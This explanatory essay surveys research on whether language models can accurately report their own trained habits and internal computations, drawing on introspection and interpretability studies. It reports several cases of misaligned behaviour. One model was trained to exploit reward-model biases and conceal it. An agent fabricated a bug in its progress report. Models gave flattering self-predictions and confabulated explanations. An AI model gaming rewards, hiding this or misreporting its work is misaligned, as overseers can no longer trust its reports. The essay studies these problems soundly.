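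Across 15 models, the rank correlation between measured harm and self-rated harm was 0.79. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models averaged 0.71 for measured harm and 0.62 for self-rated harm. After retraining, measured harm fell to 0.43 and self-rated harm to 0.14. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because measured harm counts only the worst of ten replies. But self-rated harm fell by more than three quarters and measured harm by about two fifths, so someone who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining worked. The smaller models caused most of this discrepancy.

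It is also unclear whether the misaligned models were reporting on themselves. A model that has learned to produce hostile text on every subject will also produce it about itself. Calling itself evil would then be another example of that behaviour, even though the description would be accurate.

### A hidden city and an unnamed function

Models in an earlier experiment had to identify a fact that linked thousands of training examples. For *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave five cities codenames such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict their distances and directions from known places. One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The known places were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the codenamed city, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it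 had memorised.

When asked which city a codename stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. A model that knew the five possible cities, but not which codename matched which city, would be right about 20 per cent of the time. The models could also use the answer in questions about typical food in the hidden city, giving the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent when the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with that of Betley and colleagues because in both cases the model infers a pattern that many training examples share.

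In another task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names from inputs and outputs alone. It could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple ones. In a follow-up experiment, it could also define functions that added a large constant, such as x + 883. It had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

The models were worst at describing a rule when it had no name. Each model learned two of five possible functions from training examples that each used one of the two without indicating which. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they did only somewhat better than the baseline when the researchers asked them to pick the two functions from a list.

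A model can also have information that its wrong answers don't show. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of coin flips, where some coins came up heads 70 per cent of the time and others 80 per cent. The models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin consistently gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than the others did. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models from these probabilities.

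### Reporting numerical preferences

Plunkett and colleagues asked for more detail than a single word or name. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute i, the researchers drew a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100. If oᵢ is an option's value on that attribute, converted to a common scale, the option's score is

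ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

and the character takes the option with the higher score. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the flats are otherwise equal. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so he takes the first.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the models how heavily the character weighted each attribute. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the preferences the models had acquired. In separate contexts, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported preferences correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning.

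The preferences were random, so the models could not have guessed them from what people usually want in a flat. This makes the result stronger evidence than a choice between "risk" and "safety", though a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the preferences. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best figure the researchers cite for people reporting their own preferences of this kind is about 0.80.

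The experiment also included 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their existing ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on correct reports again raised the correlation, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. But these preferences were not random, so another model could perhaps have guessed them equally well from general knowledge about cereal and Victor Hugo. The experiment did not test this.

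Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. A model that has learned how Macbeth chooses may have learned a fact about Macbeth, which it can report much as it reports that Paris is in France.

### Rules that GPT-3 could follow but not state

An earlier paper, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024), used rules that anyone can state in a few words. In its dataset, ArticulateRules, a model labels strings of five words as true or false by a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 first on ordinary strings and then on strings altered to show whether it had learned a slightly different rule. For example, a model that has learned "contains 'paris'" shouldn't be misled by "parisian".

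The fine-tuned model learned ten of the rules well, labelling more than 90 per cent of new strings correctly for each (the paper's introduction gives 95 per cent or better). When the researchers asked it to state the rules, it got none right in 200 attempts. When it only had to choose between a right and a wrong explanation, it beat chance on just five or six rules (the paper gives both figures). For each rule, the researchers then trained the model on correct explanations of the other rules and asked it to state the one left out. It still scored zero on seven of the ten rules and above 15 per cent on only one.

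Every rule could be stated briefly in English, so the failure cannot be due to a limit of language. GPT-3 was evidently bad at describing patterns wherever they were stored, so its failure need not mean that it couldn't consult a rule in its weights. Each prompt also included 32 labelled strings from which a person could have worked out the rule, but GPT-3 could not. In a separate test without fine-tuning, it stated only 7 per cent of rules from examples in its context, even for the three kinds of rule that it applied best, while GPT-4 stated 72 per cent. GPT-4's score doesn't measure access to weights, because its examples were in the context.

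The model may also not have learned exactly the intended rule. Sherburn and colleagues left one type of altered string, strings with added formatting marks, out of training. The model then labelled more than 90 per cent of these strings correctly for only three of the ten rules.

### Newer models and open questions

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models, which are much better at describing things than GPT-3, in a wide range of habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, always choosing the cheapest home, or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then asked the models general questions, such as whether they had unusual characteristics that appeared only with certain prompts. The models described the trained habit less than 10 per cent of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did no better than one with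 0.6 billion.

The researchers then made many copies of a model, each with a different known habit, and trained a single adapter to make any copy describe its own habit. They tested it on copies with habits that were not in its training data, and the descriptions were now correct 38 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 77 per cent for the largest.

The adapter is the same for every copy, so it can't contain the description of a habit it wasn't trained on. That information must come from the copy's own weights, which evidently contained more than the earlier answers showed. But the new habits belonged to the same broad categories as the old ones, so the adapter may have helped partly by teaching the models what kind of answer to give.

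Another test used a larger model, which its developers had trained to exploit dozens of biases in a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this. The larger model admitted to exploiting 2 of 52 biases without the adapter and 16 with it. Even with the adapter, it never stated the aim that connected these habits, which was to raise its reward score.

### Forecasts that fit any assistant

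These experiments mostly concern habits that researchers had just added. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked how well models can predict the behaviour they already have. They used nine behavioural tests and twelve model entries from six laboratories. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were three frontier models, each entered twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

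Each test covers many situations. In the sycophancy test, for instance, a user objects to a model's correct answer, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons that answer in each academic subject. They ask the model to predict this rate for each subject, then calculate the correlation between predicted and actual rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, because its predictions don't show where it is more likely to give in. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would not give in on any subject.

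Blandfort and Pawar compared these predictions with ones that required no knowledge of the particular model. The figures below are average correlations across models and tests.

| Information supplied | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its measured behaviour in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28 for another model given the same record |
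| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

With the exact items, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is too small to distinguish from zero. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, at +0.35. Each model's predictions matched its own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25.

One might object that the models behave so similarly that they have nothing distinctive to report. To check this, the researchers calculated how well a model's behaviour could be predicted from the average behaviour of the others. If that correlation is r, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the share of behaviour specific to the model is at most about

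1 − (r / c)²

For example, if r = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the share is about 0.69. The share was only 0.04 on the test of which academic subjects the models find hard, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing there. It reached 0.97 on tests of whether agents break company policies, but self-reports were nearly useless there too.

Asking a model about itself also made its answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the situation predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models were given the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the findings they specified in advance.

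The researchers found a little information specific to the model. After they removed what the other models' behaviour could predict, forecasts made from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour. This could be self-knowledge, or it could come from a closer reading of the items than the other models' average reflects. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were not measurably better than the smaller models', but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

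Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. Measuring the new behaviour and training again would change it again. Training on rates for whole situations did not help with forecasts from exact items, and training on single prompts did not help models predict their general tendencies.

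### How both sets of results can hold

Part of the disagreement comes from what the scores measure. Betley and colleagues asked whether a model could describe an overall tendency, such as taking risks. Blandfort and Pawar's main score depends on whether the model can predict in which situations the tendency is stronger. A model that correctly described itself as prone to give in, but predicted the same rate for history and physics, would pass the first kind of test and score zero on the second. This difference can't explain all of the disagreement, because the models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests also underestimated the overall level, by 19 percentage points on average.

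A model's ability to state a rule probably also depends on how it learned the behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples pushes a model in one direction, which can change both its choices and what it says about itself. A chatbot's older habits developed in a less simple way. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, but that nothing in training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. On this view, a model asked about an older habit describes a typical assistant, and training in how a good assistant talks may make the description more favourable.

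Shenoy and colleagues compared how often models described the same habits when they learned them before the adapter was trained and when they learned them afterwards. With the adapter, models described the newer habits 22 and 26 per cent of the time and the older ones 8 and 10 per cent. Without the adapter, models never described either. This fits the idea that recent changes are easier to report, but the experiment covered only two habits, and even the older ones came from deliberate fine-tuning.

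Models can also report a routine more easily when the question names what they have to describe. Plunkett and colleagues asked for a number beside "ceiling height", and Bozoukov and colleagues asked about risk, but Qwen3 got no hint that its mentions of tidal pools were worth reporting. The fine distinctions in Macbeth's preferences were therefore easier to report than the tidal pool habit, which a person could describe in five words. This makes it difficult to treat a model's silence as evidence that its routine is hard to put into words, since a more specific question might have drawn out the answer.

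General knowledge can make a self-report correct without making it informative about the model. "I sometimes agree with users too readily" is true of many chatbots, and any of them could learn the sentence from articles about the others. Researchers can rule out this explanation by using random preferences or by comparing the model's answers with those of other models. The results above on Macbeth's preferences and the hidden cities are the hardest to explain this way. In both cases, researchers had recently put the information into the weights, and they asked about something with a name.

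### Testing a definition by using it

A correct description of a rule should also work as an instruction. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed coining words for concepts that people lack, and later, with Tafjord, they taught such words to Gemma 3 4B. A language model represents each token it reads by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new token and trained only its embedding. The training examples were ordinary questions followed by a request for an answer of the new kind, with replies that were, for instance, flattering or only one sentence long. The new word then appears in the context, but its meaning is in the trained embedding and is not defined in words.

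The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what answers of that kind are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a written definition. They then gave Gemma the definition in place of the word and measured how much of the trained change in behaviour it reproduced:

(score with the definition − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

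A result of 100 per cent means the definition has as strong an effect as the training examples. Hewitt and colleagues ran the same test with the new word itself and with single-word synonyms Gemma had suggested.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Written definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
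| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definitions did almost as well as the trained words, but a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate definition. The definition for wrong answers called for confused or unhelpful replies, and perhaps a random string of characters. The resulting answers scored about 9.3 for wrongness on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with an average of 7.6 for the training examples, and were probably wrong in a different way. Comparing individual answers, rather than average scores, would show whether the definition and the word lead to the same behaviour.

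Gemini may also have done more than summarize Gemma's replies to the questions. In the case of "like", those replies may themselves have used the word unusually often, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this habit and described it. The definition would then be Gemini's outside description of how Gemma writes, even though Gemma supplied the text.

Some of Gemma's own synonyms worked for reasons that a reader would be unlikely to guess. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word that produced one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". A person asked for "a lack answer" would probably have to ask what that meant, but the request cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the length of the training examples. It also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

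## What does the inside of the network show about doing and saying?

A model can describe its behaviour correctly and still be wrong about how it produces that behaviour. To check its account of the process, researchers need their own record of what the network computed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) obtained such a record for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, as it added 36 and 59.

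### Two paths to 95

The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another path finds the last digit, using a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Later layers combine the two results, and the model answers 95.

The estimate can be this rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so at most one of them lies within 4 of any estimate. Here 95 is 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away.

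When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The traced paths do include looking up 6 plus 9, but they contain no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learned to add as training adjusted its weights to give right answers, and nothing in this training requires the explanation to match the method.

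To trace the paths, the researchers built a replacement model, a second network that imitates part of the language model. They did this because a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. The replacement model has 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* that these features stand in for the layers that process each token separately.

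The researchers labeled the features used in addition by recording each one's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a 100 by 100 grid of these sums, a feature for sums near 92 is active along a diagonal band, and a feature for "6 plus 9" is active at regularly spaced points. A program then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. The researchers removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

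The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions by changing features in the original model. One test used a bibliography in which the model was about to write the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the "6 plus 9" feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with the features for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

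This is strong evidence that the last-digit path affects the model's output, but the method has serious limits. The researchers say that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The model may therefore also use a carrying step that the method missed, although the traced paths can produce the answer without one. The mismatch also comes from one answer about one sum, so it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong.

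### Invented reasons in people

People also give reasons for their choices that don't match what caused them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

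Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice, such as which pair of stockings they prefer, using shared ideas about why someone would make it. An outsider with the same ideas would explain the choice equally well. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this pattern, because anyone who has been to school could have written it without observing the model. Blandfort and Pawar's results also fit, because models predicted their own behaviour hardly better than they predicted other models'.

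Critics have questioned how much the stocking study shows. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to notice influences that appear only when researchers compare many participants. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the latest pair if it was no worse than the others. If so, position mattered only because it set the order of inspection, and a shopper who denied choosing by position was right about what she had considered. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly well on what they are attending to while they work, but much less well on why they did something earlier.

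Some striking human cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient two pictures at once. A chicken's claw went to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene went to his right. He then picked a matching picture with each hand, a chicken with his right and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

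Few such patients exist, and researchers disagree about how divided they are. In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues reported two patients who could say whether and where an object had appeared on either side of their visual field. The comparison with Claude is also loose. The patient's speaking hemisphere never received the snow scene, but a language model's attention can still reach the activations from doing a sum while it writes its explanation, so a missing connection can't be the whole reason for Claude's mistake.

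The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the addition case with human confabulation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They caution, however, that the evidence for such a split between doing and saying in models is still thin. The paper they comment on tests more directly which parts of a network its speech depends on.

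### Finding what a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with the activations h at one layer. A program calculates how a small change in h would alter the final layer's activations, at the same token and at every later one. It averages these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts:

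J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model's last step multiplies the final activations by a fixed matrix, U, to give every token a logit. The product UJ therefore contains one direction for each token. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" raises the logit of "spider", on average across contexts. Without the averaging, the method would also pick up effects specific to one text.

The program reads a set of activations by listing the tokens whose directions match them best. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. About 25 directions are typically active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such directions can reproduce. This part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

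The researchers tested whether this small part controls what a model reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. They then computed a vector for each concept without using the lens, by recording the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical vector's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5 per cent. Swapping the remainder had no effect when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions fixed.

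The method selects directions for their influence on later words, so they should have some link with the model's reports. Their effect on reasoning is more surprising. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions that depended on an unstated concept, swapping the J-space part of that concept produced the corresponding answer 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest of the concept did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

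Another experiment changed a model's behavior by training what it would say if asked to reflect. The researchers took transcripts of unfinished tasks, added a request to reflect, and fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical reflections. They then tested it without that request. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 before fine-tuning to 0.07 after. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the fine-tuned model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

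### What carries on without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks that depend on the same piece of information. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". In another, it read lines of similar width while they replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

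| Task | Usual answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |
| State the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text and break the line | At the usual width | At the usual width |

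The examples are typical of the eight passages in the language experiment and the eleven in the line-length experiment. The model must use information about the passage's language to continue in Spanish and keep track of line length to break lines evenly. It evidently does both with representations outside the J-space. Almost no number words appeared in the lens while the model was continuing the text, but they did appear when the question required a count.

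This is the most direct evidence so far that a routine can run in a part of the network that the model's speech does not draw on. But the model could report the line's length when asked, so that information was not permanently unavailable to its speech.

A correct report that a line has 46 characters leaves out how the model decides where to break it. Neel Nanda, who led the earlier study of modular addition and wrote one of the invited commentaries, makes a related distinction between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm that uses them. He expects the lens to reveal mostly variables.

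When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in later layers. A report based on these readings could list every intermediate total correctly but leave out how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. The account of carrying the 1 was wrong about this kind of step.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for tokens that the model was likely to say next. Even the most severe version hardly affected the model's performance on multiple-choice questions or its judgements of whether a text was positive or negative and whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance in mathematics fell less when it could write out its working,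 presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

The grammar result is relevant to implicit norms because people can often tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to say which rule it breaks. The model kept making such judgements with much of its ready-to-say content removed. The test measured only the judgements, so it doesn't show whether the model could still have explained them.

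Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need it, but the claim that automatic routines run outside the J-space and deliberate ones run inside it would then be true by definition.

### Doubts about the lens

The lens can miss a concept that has no single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Many other concepts take a phrase or a sentence to express. The lens has no direction for such a concept, which puts it outside the measured J-space, but the model might still be able to explain it. The lens is also nearly unreadable in the first third of the network, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists from later layers.

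Nanda and two colleagues tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the effect on reports weakly and the multilingual results more clearly, but could not reproduce the poetry or arithmetic results. On questions with an unstated step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This suggests that some swaps may work simply because the directions for related concepts, such as "France" and "Paris", overlap, so changing one partly changes the other. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for that model. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy, and he accepts the main claim that models store intermediate results in a space the lens can partly read.

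His team also found that single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are part of Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. They might have missed this with an English vocabulary. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The result is preliminary, and such pushing can damage a model in other ways. If it holds up, the lens would in this case show what the model is working out as well as the values it has reached. The result would also support Hewitt and colleagues' point that the available words limit which machine concepts people notice.

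Patrick Butlin and three colleagues raise a different doubt in their commentary. They find it compelling that some representations can be both reported and used flexibly, but they are less sure that these representations form the single system that the comparison with a workspace implies. The lens selects directions that have large effects on output, and different directions might have those effects through separate mechanisms, in which case the model would have no single place from which it reports.

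### Tools that write sentences

The lens gives lists of words, which a person must interpret. Several newer tools train a language model to do the interpreting.

Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter is one of these tools. It failed on about a quarter of new habits even in the largest Qwen3 model. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Avichal Goel and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained an adapter in much the same way to describe changes in a model's weights in words. They tested it on hidden behaviours and newly learned facts.

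An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations, rather than its weights, as part of its input and answers questions about them. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about the text that produced the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that these models could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a network, even though they had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. The best oracles matched or beat other tools that read a network's internals on all four main tests, and every other method on three.

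In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so it needs no correct answers.

All these tools can produce a fluent description that is wrong. An oracle is a language model, so it can write a plausible answer from general knowledge when it gets little information from the activations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that tools of this kind carry an added risk of confabulation. Tools trained to read networks can therefore give the expected account instead of the one the evidence supports, as Claude did when it explained its sum.

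The problem remains even when the reconstruction is close. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, yet reports depend heavily on it, so a description from which a program could recover 90 per cent of the variance might in principle omit everything in the J-space. A description might also get the general subject right and a crucial detail wrong, if the activations for the right and wrong detail are similar. The two models could also come to use words in a private way that allows good reconstruction but misleads a human reader.

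A description can also be true of the activations but irrelevant to the behaviour. A tool that reported "the model has registered that this passage is in Spanish" would have been right in all four tasks above that used the Spanish passage. But the representation the researchers swapped was not what kept the continuation in Spanish.

Researchers can check for these errors by testing the tool on models deliberately trained to have a known habit, and by giving it activations from a copy without the habit. If the tool still describes the habit, its description isn't based on the activations. Researchers can also change a representation and see whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts, which tests whether the representation affects behaviour. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence. Nanda says the lens and natural language autoencoders may agree partly because both rely on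 how the model represents words. He also doubts the reference answers in one of the tests that compared them, because he isn't confident enough in the autoencoders.

### When the nearest words describe another task

An older experiment shows how badly one simple way of translating vectors into words can fail. Developers can adapt a model to a task without changing its weights by placing a few trained vectors at the start of its input, where the embeddings of an instruction would normally go. Because these vectors take the place of words, one way to translate them is to find the word whose embedding is closest to each vector and read the result as the instruction learned in training.

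Daniel Khashabi and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained vectors to perform a task while keeping them close to the embeddings of a text they had chosen. Even when the text defined a different or contradictory task, the vectors still performed the original one with accuracy within 2 per cent of the best they could achieve. Such mismatches were easier to produce in larger models.

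Nearness between vectors is thus a poor guide to what they do. Infinitely many vectors lie close to each word's embedding, and the network can respond to small differences between them. Although the nearest words were wrong, correct words for the trained routine did exist, because the tasks were ordinary ones that anyone can state in a sentence, such as deciding whether a review is positive.

### No words, or the wrong words?

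The addition case is similar. Claude's account was wrong, yet a person can read the description of the two paths and use it to add other numbers. The habits that Qwen models failed to mention also had short descriptions, and a trained adapter could recover most of them. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that developers had trained to score well with a biased reward model, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on ordinary prompts. In all these cases the routine could be put into words, but the model's own reports did not include it. Nanda cautions that training like that in the last case can make its narrow subject prominent in a model's internals, so a habit acquired in ordinary training might be harder to find.

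These successes are a biased sample. Researchers recognise a routine inside a network when they find a description for it, and most of the habits in these tests began as sentences that the researchers wrote. A routine with no short description would look like many unlabelled features or a list of tokens that made no sense. Both results are common, but a poor tool would also produce them.

A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is following a rule that fits its answer. The prompt described a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles and asked for the most useful further question. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, which would help to distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. Its features for heart failure drew on the swollen ankles and breathlessness. But its features for a blocked artery received only weak input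 from any of the listed symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions at all. The rule "Ask about the symptom that separates the most likely diagnoses" fits the answer very well, but the model may instead have added up many small associations. Nobody has listed those associations, though it might be possible.

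## How does acting on an implicit routine differ from following an instruction?

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, had acquired a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI's coding program Codex therefore gave the model a system prompt that banned talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported. Unlike the habit, which is in the weights, the ban works only when its words are in the context.

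### Changing a rule

OpenAI could introduce the ban by adding a sentence to a text file, but finding the source of the habit took much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces it to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that ChatGPT users could choose. A reward signal for that style gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the other styles. The remaining third of the mentions came from responses where the user had not chosen the personality.

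OpenAI then retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* adds that GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the new model had the habit too.

Deleting an instruction also restores the earlier behaviour exactly, because the weights haven't changed. In a fresh context without the instruction, every continuation has the same probability as before. Retraining doesn't guarantee a return to the earlier behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues' misaligned trivia models, for example, stayed partly harmful after retraining on correct answers.

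The contrast is weaker when developers keep a routine in an adapter or a steering vector. They can remove either one as quickly as they can delete a sentence, which restores the original model. But they can't easily revise the routine. Someone who wants Codex to discuss pigeons can add an exception to the written ban, but nobody knows which of an adapter's numbers to change to get the same result.

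### When an instruction conflicts with training

Leibo and colleagues expect trained routines to prevail in cases of conflict, writing that implicit norms "appear to take precedence over explicit norms". In their example, a person feels obliged to give money to people in a distant country, but stops feeling obliged after reflecting that much richer people give nothing. Such reasoning can cancel an obligation that someone is deliberating about, but it rarely works on an implicit norm, which in their theory only repetition can change. They use the same idea to explain why altering a model's weights is "a much more robust way" to get a behaviour than prompting for it.

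This argument shows at most that people can't easily reason their way out of an implicit norm. It doesn't show that the norm will override an explicit rule they still accept. A British driver in France may spend weeks feeling inclined to drive on the left and still keep to the right.

In the theory's own examples, too, either the habit or the explicit rule can prevail. Alice would normally never eat a plate, but the sentence "this plate is edible" in her memory could lead her to do it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The quick, habitual answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but working through the equations step by step corrects this to 5 cents. Leibo and colleagues add that a distracting task, such as rehearsing digits, interrupts this kind of reasoning but leaves habits intact. This supports the narrower claim that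 habits prevail when there is no room to apply the explicit rule. Researchers could test this on a language model by limiting how much it may write before it answers.

One work cited for the claim about robustness is a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who used human ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 85 per cent of the time, and still preferred them 71 per cent of the time when the original model's prompt included examples of good answers. Training therefore worked better than prompting when both aimed at the same behaviour, but the comparison doesn't show what happens when they aim at opposite behaviours.

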